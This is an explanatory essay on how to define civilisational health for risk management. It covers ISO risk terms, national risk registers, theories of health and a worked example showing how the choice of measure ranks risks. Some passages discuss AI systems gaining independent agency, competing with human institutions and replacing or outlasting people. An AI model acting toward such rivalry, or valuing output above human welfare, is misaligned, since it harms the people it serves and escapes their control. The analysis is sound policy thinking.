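# Defining civilisational health for risk management

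## Why risk management has to say what it protects

Civilisational health means how well a civilisation is doing, and how able it is to continue, by some stated standard. The term has no agreed definition. It comes up when people apply risk management, which is familiar from banks and engineering projects, to threats to whole societies, such as pandemics, nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Risk managers ask how a possible event would affect something they want to protect. If their description of that thing leaves out a part, they will miss threats to that part. Nobody has agreed what a description of a civilisation should contain.

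### The vocabulary of risk

*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard 31000, applies to any type of risk in any kind of organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Risk management is the coordinated work of directing an organisation while taking that effect into account.

A dinner for eight friends shows how the terms fit together. An objective is a result somebody wants, and the host wants her guests to eat well, enjoy the evening and go home unharmed. One guest, Sam, is allergic to nuts, and the tart she has bought may contain almonds. The likelihood of this risk is the chance that the tart contains almonds. ISO accepts either a probability or a general description, and allows subjective judgement, so "unlikely, going by the label" is acceptable. The impact, which ISO calls the "consequence", is how badly the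 event would affect the objective. If Sam ended up in hospital, the impact would be severe. A control is anything the host does to change the risk, such as making Sam a separate pudding. ISO warns that controls do not always have the intended effect. The separate pudding might still expose Sam to nuts if the same spoon has been used for both dishes.

She writes all this down in a list called a risk register. *Risk Management*, an article by Conrow, Madachy and colleagues in a reference guide for systems engineers, recommends writing each entry in the form "if a trigger occurs, then an outcome follows." For example, if the tart contains almonds, then Sam has an allergic reaction. The article also recommends noting possible root causes, any relevant history and the name of the person responsible, and then ranking the risks so that the worst get attention first.

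Governments keep registers of much the same form. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July 2026, lists 95 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials place each risk on a grid with five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five of impact, from minor to catastrophic. They score a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They rate a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic in impact, with a likelihood of between 5% and 25%. Officials look five years ahead for most risks but only two for malicious ones such as cyber attacks, because those can change much faster.

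The officials judge impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Together these are a working description of the country's health, though the government does not present them that way. An event that affected none of them could not score on the impact scale, however likely it was.

The host's risk register also depends on how she words her objective. If she had written "four courses, on time", she would have listed the oven failing but not a guest having nobody to talk to all evening.

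### Objectives or harms

Safety engineers often use another ISO definition. ISO Guide 51, on safety, and ISO 14971, on medical devices, define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. As Conrow and colleagues point out, this definition excludes good outcomes, although uncertainty can affect an objective for better or for worse. It also starts from identified types of harm and does not refer to anyone's objectives.

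Because the harm definition doesn't refer to aims, it can produce a very different risk register. Suppose the host has invited her employer and mainly wants a promotion. Under the objectives definition, a dull conversation becomes a serious risk, and Sam's allergy counts to the extent that a reaction would hurt her chances. Under the harm definition, Sam's reaction stays near the top whatever the host wants, because injury is always on the list of harms. A fixed list suits regulators who have to protect the public from other people's projects, and Conrow and colleagues find the harm definition in wide use where projects must meet standards for public health and safety. But the list is also closed, so a register of injuries would leave out loneliness at the table, however severe.

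Both definitions are hard to apply to a civilisation. ISO wrote its general standard for organisations, which have owners or directors who can state their objectives. A civilisation has no such people, so whoever draws up the analysis ends up supplying the objectives as well. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of catastrophic risk, asks how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of analyses that may affect people who do not share their values, and says the field has not yet established how.

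A list of harms avoids some disagreement, since nearly everyone agrees that deaths and ruined houses are bad. It works less well for slow change. The UK government uses one method to assess sudden emergencies and another for what it calls chronic risks, which wear away at the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* adds "community" to what these risks erode.

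An official can count deaths, but to show that a way of life has eroded rather than just changed, she needs a standard by which the earlier one was better. Railways and washing machines ended ways of life that few people want back. So once the harm definition covers more than physical harm to people and buildings, it needs a view of what is worth keeping, even though it seemed not to depend on anyone's aims.

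### Health as the thing at risk

In *Risk-First Software Development* and its companion website, the software architect Rob Moffat uses the word "health" for what both definitions presuppose. He argues more broadly that all work on a project manages some risk. In an example from Risk-First's *Quick Summary*, a programmer who improves a login screen is reducing the risk that users will not sign up.

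The Risk-First chapter *Health* starts by observing that bankers and insurers think about risk mainly in terms of money, while many risks in life have nothing to do with money. It proposes that risks affect the health of a thing, which can be a human body, a software product, a film production, a company or a state. Health can mean anything from bare survival to how precarious a position is. The largest-scale example is an earlier edition of the British risk register, which the chapter treats as a way of looking after the health of a nation.

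"Health" has one clear advantage over "objective", which is that it can describe things that have not declared any aims, such as a child or a patch of soil. Perhaps it can also describe a civilisation with no central body to set its aims. But the word is also risky because it sounds medical, which suggests that an expert could determine a civilisation's health by examining it. Doctors largely agree on what a healthy heart does, but there is no comparable agreement about civilisations, and using the word "health" does not resolve that dispute.

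Moffat also notes that things with their own health are nested inside one another, and that their interests can conflict. An employee's heroic effort may save a project but harm the employee. The project manager would record that effort in the risk register as a control, while the employee's doctor would record it as a risk, because they are protecting different things, even though neither is wrong about the facts. Similarly, a company's lobbying may help the company but harm the state or its citizens. The health of a civilisation is meant to be the outermost case, so it includes all of these conflicts, as well as any between its people and the firms and machines they have built.

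The problem becomes acute in Risk-First's *Synthetic Intelligence Rivalry*, one of seven entries in a framework of AI risks to society. *Synthetic Intelligence Rivalry* covers AI systems that develop independent agency and compete with human institutions, for instance as firms that run with hardly any people. It states that risk management fails unless the people doing it "define health to cover the thing we care about", and then offers two competing models.

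In the human-sustaining civilisation model, health means human interests such as economic stability, job security and social well-being. The priorities are human prosperity, political stability and ethical governance of AI. In the post-human civilisation model, health means economic and technological growth, potentially at the expense of human participation. The priorities are efficiency, optimisation, stability, "anti-fragility" (the capacity to gain from shocks) and resource allocation, potentially without regard for human well-being.

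Each model suggests a measure, meaning a rule for scoring or ranking states of the world. The human-sustaining model suggests a human-centred measure, which scores a civilisation by how well human lives go, while the post-human model suggests a growth-centred one, based on output, energy use or technical capability, regardless of who benefits.

These models are only a start, though. Risk-First gives each one a few lines and no formula. It has no list of observable quantities to track, no weights for comparing a fall in job security with a rise in prosperity, and no baseline for measuring losses. Risk-First's *Societal AI Risk Framework* itself lists how to measure "loss of human control" before it is too late as an open question.

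The few lines also combine things that a usable measure would have to separate. The priorities include both ethical governance of AI, which is a way of keeping people well, and prosperity, which is part of being well. Job security and social well-being usually occur together today, but a society that paid everyone a good income without jobs would separate them, and the human-sustaining model doesn't specify which should take priority. "Stability" appears in both models, presumably meaning in one that governments do not fall and in the other that production does not stop.

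The post-human model combines the claim that growth is what counts with the claim that it does not matter if humans drop out of the process. People can hold these claims separately. For example, a finance minister who watches gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces, uses growth as a guide without wanting a country free of people. The name "post-human" therefore suits the combination better than it suits growth alone.

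Even so, the sketch shows that the rest of the analysis depends on which model is chosen. Risk-First gives AI rivalry a risk score of "Medium" because the consequences could range from economic disruption to conflicts over resources, and it lists national regulation and international oversight among the practices that reduce the risk. Most of that entry assumes the human-sustaining model. If health is judged by growth alone, an economy improves when AI-run firms outproduce human ones, and a regulator who holds those firms back threatens its health. A destructive fight over resources would count as a loss under either model. The "Medium" score therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody picks a model, but the page gives the score at the top and introduces the models at the end.

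The paper ends with two questions that it says people must answer before they apply risk management: whether to intervene so that AI remains subservient to human needs, or to accept that AI might reshape civilisation in ways beyond our control. These questions combine what people value with what they think can be done, so they are not simply the two models restated as policies. Someone who cares only about how human lives go may still think resistance is hopeless, while someone who thinks intervention is feasible may object to it because it would slow growth. Knowing what a person would do about AI therefore does not tell us which measure that person holds.

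The two models come from a website by Rob Moffat, who also wrote the book. In his talk *If Development is a Game, How Do I Win?* (2022), he describes a career spent mainly building risk and finance systems for banks, and SE Radio's *Rob Moffat on Risk-First Software Development* (2026) introduces him as chief technical architect at the FinTech Open Source Software Foundation. The page with the two models has no byline or date. It belongs to a framework that accompanies the book's chapter on AI risks, as Risk-First's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Framework* explains. The book's current edition, Moffat's *Risk-First Software Development, Second Edition* (2026), appeared on 17 February 2026, which gives only a rough idea of the page's date. The page is best read as a practitioner's clear statement of a problem for people who build software, and it would be unfair to judge it as a worked-out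 theory of welfare.

To use either model, a risk manager would need to know what "health" can mean for a civilisation, what each measure counts, and whether anyone can make either of them usable.

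## What "health" can mean when it is said of a civilisation

People call all sorts of things healthy. A gardener who calls soil healthy means that plants will grow in it, and a party secretary who calls the party healthy means that its membership is strong and rising. Risk-First adds the example of a table, which is healthy if it is not about to collapse. Moffat concludes that the word is overloaded and separates five meanings, which he applies to everything from batteries to states.

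An island makes a convenient test case. Ten thousand people live on it and grow a single crop on low ground beside the sea. They are rich, well fed and on good terms with one another, and tonight a storm will wash the whole place away. (Moffat has a smaller version of this example, with one contented person on the island.)

### Five meanings and one island

The simplest meaning of health is survival. Scientists have no clear definition of a living thing, so they describe what living things do, such as taking in energy, keeping their internal state steady and responding to changes around them. Risk-First extends the idea to firms, which are alive until they go bust, and to dinner parties, which are alive until they end. A country is alive as long as people are taking part in it. The island is therefore alive now, which is the best score it can get on this measure, and it would get the same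 score after a famine that killed a third of the islanders.

Defining survival also requires a rule for deciding when a civilisation has ended. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure that coordinates action across long stretches of time and space and changes its environment in an organised way. A civilisation can change a great deal and still be the same one. The Meiji Restoration transformed Japan in the nineteenth century, yet arguably continued the existing civilisation. Sandberg's definition does not mention people, while Moffat's test for a country requires them. An economy of machines that mined, planned and repaired itself might meet Sandberg's definition but would fail Moffat's test.

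Fitness is how well a thing compares with others like it. A battery is healthy if it holds nearly as much charge as a new one. For a person, doctors measure resting heart rate or use a questionnaire such as the SF-36, which covers physical and mental functioning. For a state, Risk-First lists gross domestic product, employment and education. The islanders would score very well, with the biggest harvest per head for a thousand miles, but that figure doesn't show who eats the harvest. Moffat makes a similar point about a car plant, which can make an impressive hundred cars a day without selling them. Fitness also requires something to compare with, and there is no as-new civilisation to serve as the standard, as there is for a battery.

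Moffat uses "critical acclaim" for the sense of health in which something is judged at the end, as a film or a dinner party is. He treats the work up to that point as a bet on a future outcome. When a civilisation ends, there may be nobody left to judge it. Historians can judge Rome because they live in a different civilisation. A risk manager could not use such a judgement, since it comes after the last chance to act. She could collect opinions along the way, as software firms do with trial versions, but the islanders would still rate their society as excellent tonight.

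Health can also mean control of the resources needed to survive and function, which Risk-First calls "power and safety". A state uses land, labour and capital to feed armies, build roads and issue currency. If those resources run out or are stolen, it can fall into civil war. This definition captures dangers that output figures miss, such as a prosperous country's dependence on one hostile neighbour for all its grain. However, a dictator who firmly controls the mines and the army also scores well, even if he mistreats the miners.

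The island meets all these criteria until the storm arrives, which is why Moffat adds exposure to risk. A person can feel well and then die suddenly from an inherited heart condition. On this view, living in a house likely to catch fire makes someone less healthy, even before a fire starts. The islanders are highly exposed in this sense. But exposure cannot define health by itself, because it has to be exposure to some loss. The islanders could lose their lives, their harvest or their command of the land, and each of those losses falls under one of the other meanings. A handful of hermits in a well-stocked bunker would have very little exposure, but few people would consider them a model of civilisation.

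Medical writers disagree about whether being at risk is a kind of ill health. The philosopher Christopher Boorse separates the two in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). Having an appendix makes appendicitis possible, but is not itself a disease. He also gives the example of Lucrezia Borgia, who supposedly took small doses of arsenic until she could share a poisoned dish with her enemies. Her tolerance did not in itself make her healthier, although it left her healthier than her enemies after the meal. More recent medicine has moved some way towards treating risk as disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes an "actuarial" model, in which a raised risk, such as that indicated by high blood pressure, counts as a disease even without symptoms.

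On Boorse's view the islanders are healthy but in danger, while on the actuarial view they are already ill. For risk management it is safer to record condition and prospects separately, because a single score could be the same for a rich island in the path of a storm, which needs a sea wall, and a hungry island on high ground, which needs food.

### Normal function and the missing comparison group

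Boorse wanted to define health using biological facts alone, without any opinion about what is good. His definition starts from function, which is what a part regularly contributes to survival and reproduction across a whole population. The heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping typically helps the animal survive and reproduce. Boorse also imagines a squirrel that catches its tail in a crack and so avoids being run over by a car. The tail saved that squirrel's life, but protection from cars is not a function of squirrels' tails, because they do not typically provide it.

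Boorse defines health relative to a reference class, a group of organisms with the same basic design, which for him means an age group of one sex of one species. A part's normal function is what it typically contributes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. An organism is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions, on typical occasions, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. Boorse sets the level some distance below the population's average and accepts that the distance is a matter of convention.

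An organ can perform unusually well and still be healthy, as a long-distance runner's heart does. But Boorse distinguishes how efficiently a process works from how much of it there is. A thyroid gland that secretes too much hormone is harmful, as is one that secretes too little, because its function is to supply the right amount. By analogy, a civilisation that doubled its energy use would be healthier only if the extra energy helped it achieve some goal better.

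Somebody would have to name a civilisation's goal. Boorse concedes that even in biology the highest goals depend partly on the biologist's interests, since the same behaviour often serves the individual, the species, the genes and the ecological balance. He chooses individual survival and reproduction by following the practice of physiology textbooks. There are no such textbooks for civilisations, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a civilisation to reproduce.

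The reference class is a bigger problem for Boorse's definition. Sandberg thinks it probably already makes more sense to speak of one global civilisation than of several. If there is only one, it is its own average. Anything it did, including poisoning its own water, would then be typical, so by Boorse's definition it could never be ill.

An analyst might assemble a comparison group from past societies instead. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, shows how much judgements of health depend on who is in such a group. If heavy drinkers form their own class, a damaged liver is normal for that class and the drinkers are healthy. Boorse cannot exclude the class on the ground that its members are ill, because he needs the class to determine who is ill. Nor can he exclude it as unnatural, since groups of sick people also occur in nature. Requiring members to be alike does not help, because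 people with a genetic syndrome can closely resemble one another. Defining classes by genetic design would admit Down's syndrome as well as maleness. Kingma finds no empirical fact that makes "women" a proper reference class and "short-sighted people" an improper one.

Kingma uses homosexuality as a test case. Boorse's reference classes, which include age and sex, make it a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function among men. If sexual orientation is added to the list, homosexuality counts as normal and healthy, though the biological facts are the same. Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his classes are the ones that the concept of health is about, and that choosing to use this concept does not make it value-laden, just as a builder's preference for wood over concrete does not make "wood" a value-laden word. She accepts the reply and agrees that his account is value-free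 once somebody has fixed the classes. But she objects that fixing them is itself a value judgement, and that it settles the disputed cases in advance.

Whether a civilisation counts as healthy would depend almost entirely on the class it is compared with. Today's world is very healthy compared with the farming societies of 1700, because most of its children survive to adulthood. If the class consists of industrial economies that burn coal and oil, burning coal and oil counts as normal functioning, much as a damaged liver would count as normal in a class of heavy drinkers.

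Comparing today's countries with one another would supply plenty of cases but miss any fault that they all share. If every government neglected pandemics to the same degree, for example, no country would look unhealthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a parallel objection to Boorse, that tooth decay is plainly a pathology even though it is widespread enough to be statistically normal.

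Near the end of *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Sigmund Freud asked whether whole civilisations, possibly even all of humanity, might have become neurotic. A doctor can start diagnosing a single patient by comparing him with the people around him, whom the doctor assumes to be normal. The doctor can't make that comparison if everybody in a society has the same neurosis. Freud added that even the most accurate diagnosis would be of doubtful use, because nobody has the power to make a community take the treatment. He still expected that someone would attempt such a diagnosis one day.

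### Complete well-being and the ability to cope

An absolute standard of health does not require a comparison group. WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", and adds that the absence of disease is not enough. By this standard, a global civilisation can be unhealthy even if it is the only one. A country can also be unhealthy even if its people have no illnesses, for example because they live in fear of the police.

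Huber, Knottnerus and colleagues (2011), in *How should we define health?*, raise three objections to the word "complete". It makes nearly everyone a patient, which encourages the makers of drugs and screening tests to find more conditions to treat. It classes people with chronic diseases as definitively ill, although many of them cope well and growing old with a chronic disease has become the norm. And nobody can measure a complete state. *Psychometric evaluation and comparison of three questionnaire versions measuring "Positive Health"* reports a further objection, that complete well-being is much closer to happiness than to health.

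Every civilisation in history would fail WHO's test of complete well-being. A test that only separates "complete" from "not complete" cannot distinguish a bad century from a catastrophic one. It would also give anyone who claimed to have a cure a permanent justification for intervening. Huber and colleagues point out that doctors tend to lower the levels of blood pressure and blood sugar at which they intervene. A government that regarded its society as always ill could similarly lower the threshold for emergency powers.

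Huber and colleagues wanted to define health as "the ability to adapt and self manage" when facing physical, emotional or social trouble, rather than as complete well-being. They took their model from environmental science, where a healthy earth can keep conditions within fairly narrow limits. The review *Definitions of positive health* reports that they later distinguished six dimensions, from bodily functions to participation in society. Other researchers have had mixed results turning these dimensions into questionnaires. Two doubted whether a 46-question version was relevant and comprehensive, while another group found a 17-question version highly reliable.

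Defining health as the ability to adapt suits a single civilisation much better than defining it as normal function, because an analyst can observe how the civilisation copes with droughts, wars and banking crises without comparing it to another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, would count as a sign of health. The islanders would seem less healthy than they did under most of Moffat's meanings, because they have only one crop and no high ground, which leaves them little room to adapt.

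However, people can adapt well and still live badly. Those who share food sensibly during a famine are managing themselves admirably, but they are still starving. A stable condition can also be an unhealthy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hypertension, in which the body settles into a state that is stable but badly regulated. A police state may be stable in the same way, and very good at adapting to threats of reform. "Self manage" also leaves open who the self is. A government that survives a crisis by conscripting its farmers has managed itself, but the farmers were following orders rather than managing themselves.

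### What ecologists made of the word

Huber's group borrowed the word "health" from environmental science, where ecologists had earlier borrowed it from medicine. In 1992 the ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed an index of ecosystem health that multiplies three components. Vigour is the amount of activity in the system, such as how much plant matter it produces. Organisation covers the diversity of its species and the connections between them. Resilience is its ability to withstand stress and recover.

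Measuring all three of Costanza's components, vigour, organisation and resilience, can reveal problems that one alone would hide. When fertiliser washes into a lake, algae multiply and vigour rises, but the fish suffocate and the web of species breaks down. Someone who tracked only vigour would report that the lake was flourishing. The island has plenty of vigour and a fair amount of organisation but almost no resilience, so an assessment using all three components would detect a weakness that the harvest figures didn't show.

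Critics thought it was a mistake to describe ecosystems as healthy or unhealthy. Glenn Suter, an ecotoxicologist, argued in 1993 that ecosystems are not organisms and so do not have an organism's properties, such as health. He also complained that a composite index hides changes in the particular things people care about. In 2001 the fisheries scientist Robert Lackey objected that the term "ecosystem health" presents a choice between values as a scientific finding.

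Suppose a farmer drains a marsh to grow wheat. She considers the land healthy, but a birdwatcher considers it a dead marsh. An ecologist can count the herons lost and the tonnes of wheat gained. If he then calls the land "unhealthy", he has sided with the birdwatcher, and people may mistake his preference for a scientific finding.

Defenders of the term, including the ecologist David Rapport, replied that human medicine also mixes values with observation, and that nobody gives up medicine for that reason. People can decide what they want from a landscape, and scientists can then find out whether it can still provide that.

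This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it supports Lackey's main point, since people have to choose the values first. Kingma reached a similar conclusion about Boorse. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because a doctor usually has one patient, who agrees that a broken leg should be mended. The farmer and the birdwatcher want different things from the same land, and the billions of people in a civilisation have at least as much to disagree about.

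In 2015 the Rockefeller Foundation–Lancet Commission, a group of researchers studying how environmental damage affects human health, applied the word "health" to civilisation. Its short definition of planetary health is the health of human civilisation and the state of the natural systems it depends on. Its longer definition includes the goal of the highest attainable standard of health, well-being and equity worldwide, which is close to the goal in WHO's constitution.

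In the Commission's short wording, "planetary health" is about the health of people, and nature matters because they depend on it, even though the term sounds as if it refers to the health of the planet itself. A deep-ocean species that no human relied on, even indirectly, would therefore have no claim to protection. The wording at least makes this human-centred choice visible, but it does not define "the health of human civilisation".

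### Sanity and virtue

Sandberg collects examples of writers who judge a civilisation by its character more than by its condition. Victor Hugo called peace the virtue of civilisation and war its crime. The writer Stewart Brand described patience as a core competency of a healthy civilisation, because environmental problems can take decades or centuries to solve. The physicist Freeman Dyson contrasted a green galaxy, which a civilisation settles carefully, with a fast-growing "technological cancer". He also discussed the possibility that a civilisation could be insane, and defined sanity as "the ability to live in harmony with nature's laws".

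In Dyson's image of cancer, growth is the disease, so a measure that recorded only growth would rate the tumour as healthier than the patient. But an observer cannot use the image to distinguish harmful growth from healthy growth. A child also grows fast, and doctors know that this is normal because they have seen other children. The philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power before wisdom, which Sandberg also cites, has the same gap. We have not yet seen an adult civilisation, so we do not know how adolescent ones usually turn out.

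Sandberg defines a civilisational virtue as an acquired trait of a civilisation that produces good outcomes or is good in itself. A civilisation can have such a trait even if not every member does. Individual scientists may be biased and stubborn, for example, while the institutions of science slowly correct their mistakes. He calls a civilisation truthful if its picture of itself matches its actual state. Truthfulness is clearly useful for risk management. If the islanders' leaders had hidden a survey of the sea defences, something would have been wrong with the island even in a year without storms.

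Judging a civilisation's character also draws attention to causes. Sandberg observes that a totalitarian state can be peaceful, and so can a world in which rival powers each fear annihilation, but he thinks neither is peaceful for good reasons. In a properly peaceful civilisation, people defuse their conflicts without violence. Counting wars would not distinguish between these cases, even though peace based on fear could end within hours.

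Only an agent that can act for reasons can have a virtue. Sandberg accepts that humanity has little of this ability at present, because no authority stands above the world's states, but he argues that it has some. He points to treaties and international institutions through which people have deliberately changed their common behaviour. Markets are a doubtful case, since they may spread prosperity without anyone aiming at it.

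In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, virtues also need a purpose, because excellence means being good at what one is for. Sandberg suggests that a civilisation's purpose might be the total well-being of its inhabitants. It might instead be excellence at the things civilisations do, such as holding together, reasoning about themselves and acting on their surroundings. An empire could excel at all of those while most of its inhabitants were miserable.

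### When the whole thrives and its members do not

One hopeful idea is that health has common features at every scale, from cells through families and firms to civilisations. On this view, healthy things sustain themselves, live in harmony with others, and have boundaries that are flexible but still work. If that were right, a risk manager could apply what doctors know about bodies and managers know about firms to civilisations.

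Cancer fits the idea well, because a tumour sustains itself for a time but harms its neighbours and spreads across the boundaries between tissues. Normal cell death fits less well. A healthy body constantly destroys its own cells, and a baby has separate fingers because the cells between them died in the womb. Nobody regards this as a tragedy, since a cell has no life that can go well or badly for it. A country that disposed of its citizens in the same way would be monstrous, however smoothly the rest worked together. So the features may well recur at every scale, but what a whole may do to its parts depends on whether the parts are people.

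Conflicts between people and the organisations they belong to are also hard to describe as failures of harmony. Risk-First gives the case of whistleblowers, who put the health of the people an organisation is harming above the health of the organisation. Suppose an employee reveals that her firm has been dumping waste in a river. She protects the families downstream, but she also damages the firm and colleagues who did nothing wrong, and the firm may well punish her. Advice to live in harmony with others doesn't help her until she knows which others come first. She cannot simply ignore the firm's health either, because, as Moffat notes, a team can hardly be healthy inside a dying organisation.

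Freud thought that the aims of civilisation conflict with those of its members. An individual mainly seeks happiness, while the main aim of cultural development is to unite many individuals into a single whole. It almost seems, he wrote, as if this would succeed best if nobody had to worry about individual happiness. Sandberg finds a milder form of the conflict in patience, which can help a civilisation last but leave the people alive at the time worse off, as may happen when a generation leaves fossil fuels in the ground for its descendants.

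Whose health should come first depends on whether a civilisation matters apart from its members. Sandberg doubts that civilisations are moral patients (beings whose own welfare counts), because it is hard to imagine one suffering while its members do fine. If he is right, vigour, resilience and patience are worth protecting for what they do for the members, and the islanders should build a sea wall to save themselves. If machines were bringing in a record harvest after the last islander had gone, someone who still called the island healthy would need another reason to value it.

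## How the choice of measure decides which risks count

An island with a record harvest and no people is doing well if health is measured in tonnes of grain, but it is a catastrophe if the measure is the number of islanders. Two risk managers could agree on every fact about the island and still disagree about its health. The disagreement arises in a short calculation that people make whenever they compare dangers, often without writing it down.

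### From a score to a list of risks

Call the measure H. It gives every state of the world a number, and a higher number means better health. The analyst also needs a baseline, which is the state against which she counts losses. For each scenario she works out

loss = H(baseline) − H(scenario)

and enters zero if the scenario scores higher than the baseline. To get the total risk, she multiplies each loss by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results:

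risk = sum of (probability × loss) over all scenarios

A scenario therefore appears on her list only if it lowers H, however dramatic it is otherwise. Its rank depends on how likely it is and how far it lowers H.

Suppose the storm threatening the island has a 2% chance each year of washing everything away. A sea wall would stop it but would take up a tenth of the fields. One analyst uses the number of living islanders as H. Over the coming year, the storm carries a risk of 0.02 × 10,000, or 200 expected deaths, and the wall would remove that risk without reducing H. Her colleague uses the harvest, which is normally 100 units a year. On that measure, the storm carries an expected loss of 2 units and the wall a certain loss of 10, so the wall appears in his risk register as five times as bad as the storm.

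He would change his mind if he looked further ahead, because a storm would end every later harvest too. Over nine years, the expected harvest is still slightly larger without the wall. Over ten years, it is about 896 units of grain without the wall and 900 with it. So a measure also needs a time period, because adding one year can change whether the wall counts as a harm or a remedy.

Even multiplying the probability of a loss by its size involves a choice, because it treats a 1% chance of losing all 10,000 islanders as equal to the certain loss of 100. In *Risk*, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff notes that averages don't distinguish a technology with a steady yearly toll from one that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. Someone who thinks losing the whole island is worse than losing the same number of people one by one would have to give large losses extra weight.

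### What a loss is a loss from

Thirty years without economic growth can be a serious loss or no loss, depending on the baseline. If output starts at 100 and stays there, there is no loss relative to the present. If people had expected growth of 2% a year, output should have reached 181, so the loss is 81. If good policy could have achieved 4%, output could have reached 324, so the loss is 224.

Each baseline has a drawback. An analyst who measures losses against the present could leave a generation of missed improvements out of her risk register. One who uses the best reachable future would find losses nearly everywhere, since even the expected growth of 2% falls 143 short of what was possible. The present is a natural choice for protecting things people already have, just as an insurer pays for the house that burned down and not the bigger one its owner had hoped to build. That baseline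 is harder to defend for a civilisation in which most people expect their children to live better than they do.

The baseline can also hide a harm that has already happened. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter on how American officials assess hazards, describes a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, most of them low-income African Americans. Chester already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites when a soil decontamination plant was proposed. State officials planned to estimate how much the new plant would add to local health risks, using the city with its existing hazards as the baseline.

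Community representatives objected that residents already bore more than their share. The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole, which allows a comparison with richer communities nearby. If those communities are the baseline, the existing pollution also counts as a loss, although the new plant's emissions would be the same in both studies.

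### Five events on three measures

The table below applies the formula to five hypothetical events, all scored as of 30 years from now. Every measure is set to 100 today. Human survival is the number of people alive. Output is everything the economy produces, whoever or whatever makes it. Human welfare is how well people's lives go, added up over everyone alive. The baseline is the expected path, on which the population holds steady, output grows by 2% a year and welfare rises more slowly.

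The pandemic happens in year 30. In the replacement scenario, machines take over nearly all work and output reaches ten times today's level. People stay alive but become much worse off. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| State in the thirtieth year | Human survival | Output | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected path (baseline) | 100 | 181 | 120 |
| Pandemic kills 1% of people | 99 (loss 1) | 179 (loss 2) | 118 (loss 2) |
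| Thirty years of stagnation | 100 (no loss) | 100 (loss 81) | 100 (loss 20) |
| People replaced, output up tenfold | 100 (no loss) | 1,000 (no loss) | 40 (loss 80) |
| Extinction, machine economy survives | 0 (loss 100) | 1,000 (no loss) | 0 (loss 120) |
| Extinction, nothing left | 0 (loss 100) | 0 (loss 181) | 0 (loss 120) |

Only the pandemic and the extinction that leaves nothing behind count as losses on all three measures. Stagnation doesn't count as a loss on the survival measure, and replacement counts only on the welfare measure. If the analyst used today's score of 100 as her baseline, stagnation wouldn't count on any measure. The pandemic would still count on the survival measure but not on the other two, because a world that has grown for thirty years and then lost 1% of its people still produces more than today's.

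Analysts who agree on the probability of every event can still spend their budgets on different risks if they use different measures. Suppose the pandemic has a 50% chance, stagnation and replacement 10% each, and the two kinds of extinction 1% each, which leaves 28% for the expected path. On the survival measure, the two extinctions rank highest with a risk of 1 each, followed by the pandemic at 0.5. On output, stagnation ranks highest at 8.1, followed by the extinction that leaves nothing at 1.8. On welfare, replacement ranks highest at 8, followed by stagnation at 2.

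The choice of measure also affects whether an intervention counts as a control or a threat. Suppose a law made the replacement of people impossible but slowed the economy, doubling the chance of stagnation to 20%. On the welfare measure, total risk would fall from 13.4 to 7.4, making the law a good control. On the output measure, total risk would rise from 10.9 to 19, so the law would belong in the register as a threat. The law would not change total risk on the survival measure.

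The formula understates this conflict because it leaves out gains. If the output analyst counted them, a 10% chance of replacement would be worth an expected 82 points, more than seven times his total expected losses. He would want to speed up replacement, and would even have to count the extinction scenario with a surviving machine economy as a gain.

The loss from replacement depends heavily on its welfare score of 40, which is an assumption. If the owners of the machines shared their gains widely, people might live far better than on the expected path, and there would be no loss. The loss remains if the owners could share their gains but don't. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, describes a common rationale for judging technologies by their total costs and benefits. An action passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Replacement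 passes that test easily because it raises output tenfold. Fischhoff proposes instead that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society. Under his rule, replacement would fail if it left any group worse off, however large the total gain.

Conflicts over remedies also occur on a small scale. The National Academies describe studies of neighbourhoods beside contaminated land, where residents disagreed about the clean-up even though their soil was equally contaminated. Younger families with children usually wanted all the contamination removed. Older couples on fixed incomes tended to want as little disturbance and expense as possible, and some opposed clean-ups that would dig up their gardens or force them to move out temporarily.

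### Coal mines, reactors and the choice of unit

Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per thousand employees. The risk analysts Crouch and Wilson published the figures in 1982, and Fischhoff attributes the difference to rising productivity.

Suppose a thousand miners dig a million tons a year, and an average of two of them die each year. The owner then buys better machinery. A thousand miners now dig two million tons a year, and an average of 2.2 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1.1, but each miner's chance of being killed has risen by a tenth.

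Crouch and Wilson thought that deaths per ton suited a country that needs a fixed amount of coal, while a labour leader might care more about deaths per employee. Assuming a fixed need matters because it settles the output in advance and leaves only the question of how many people will die producing it. Deaths per ton is less human-centred than it may sound. It divides deaths by output, so a mine can improve its score by digging faster without becoming safer for anybody who works there.

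The National Academies list nine ways analysts have measured the risk of death, including deaths per facility, per ton of toxic substance released and per million dollars of product. A chemical firm could lower its deaths per million dollars of product by raising its prices, without preventing any deaths.

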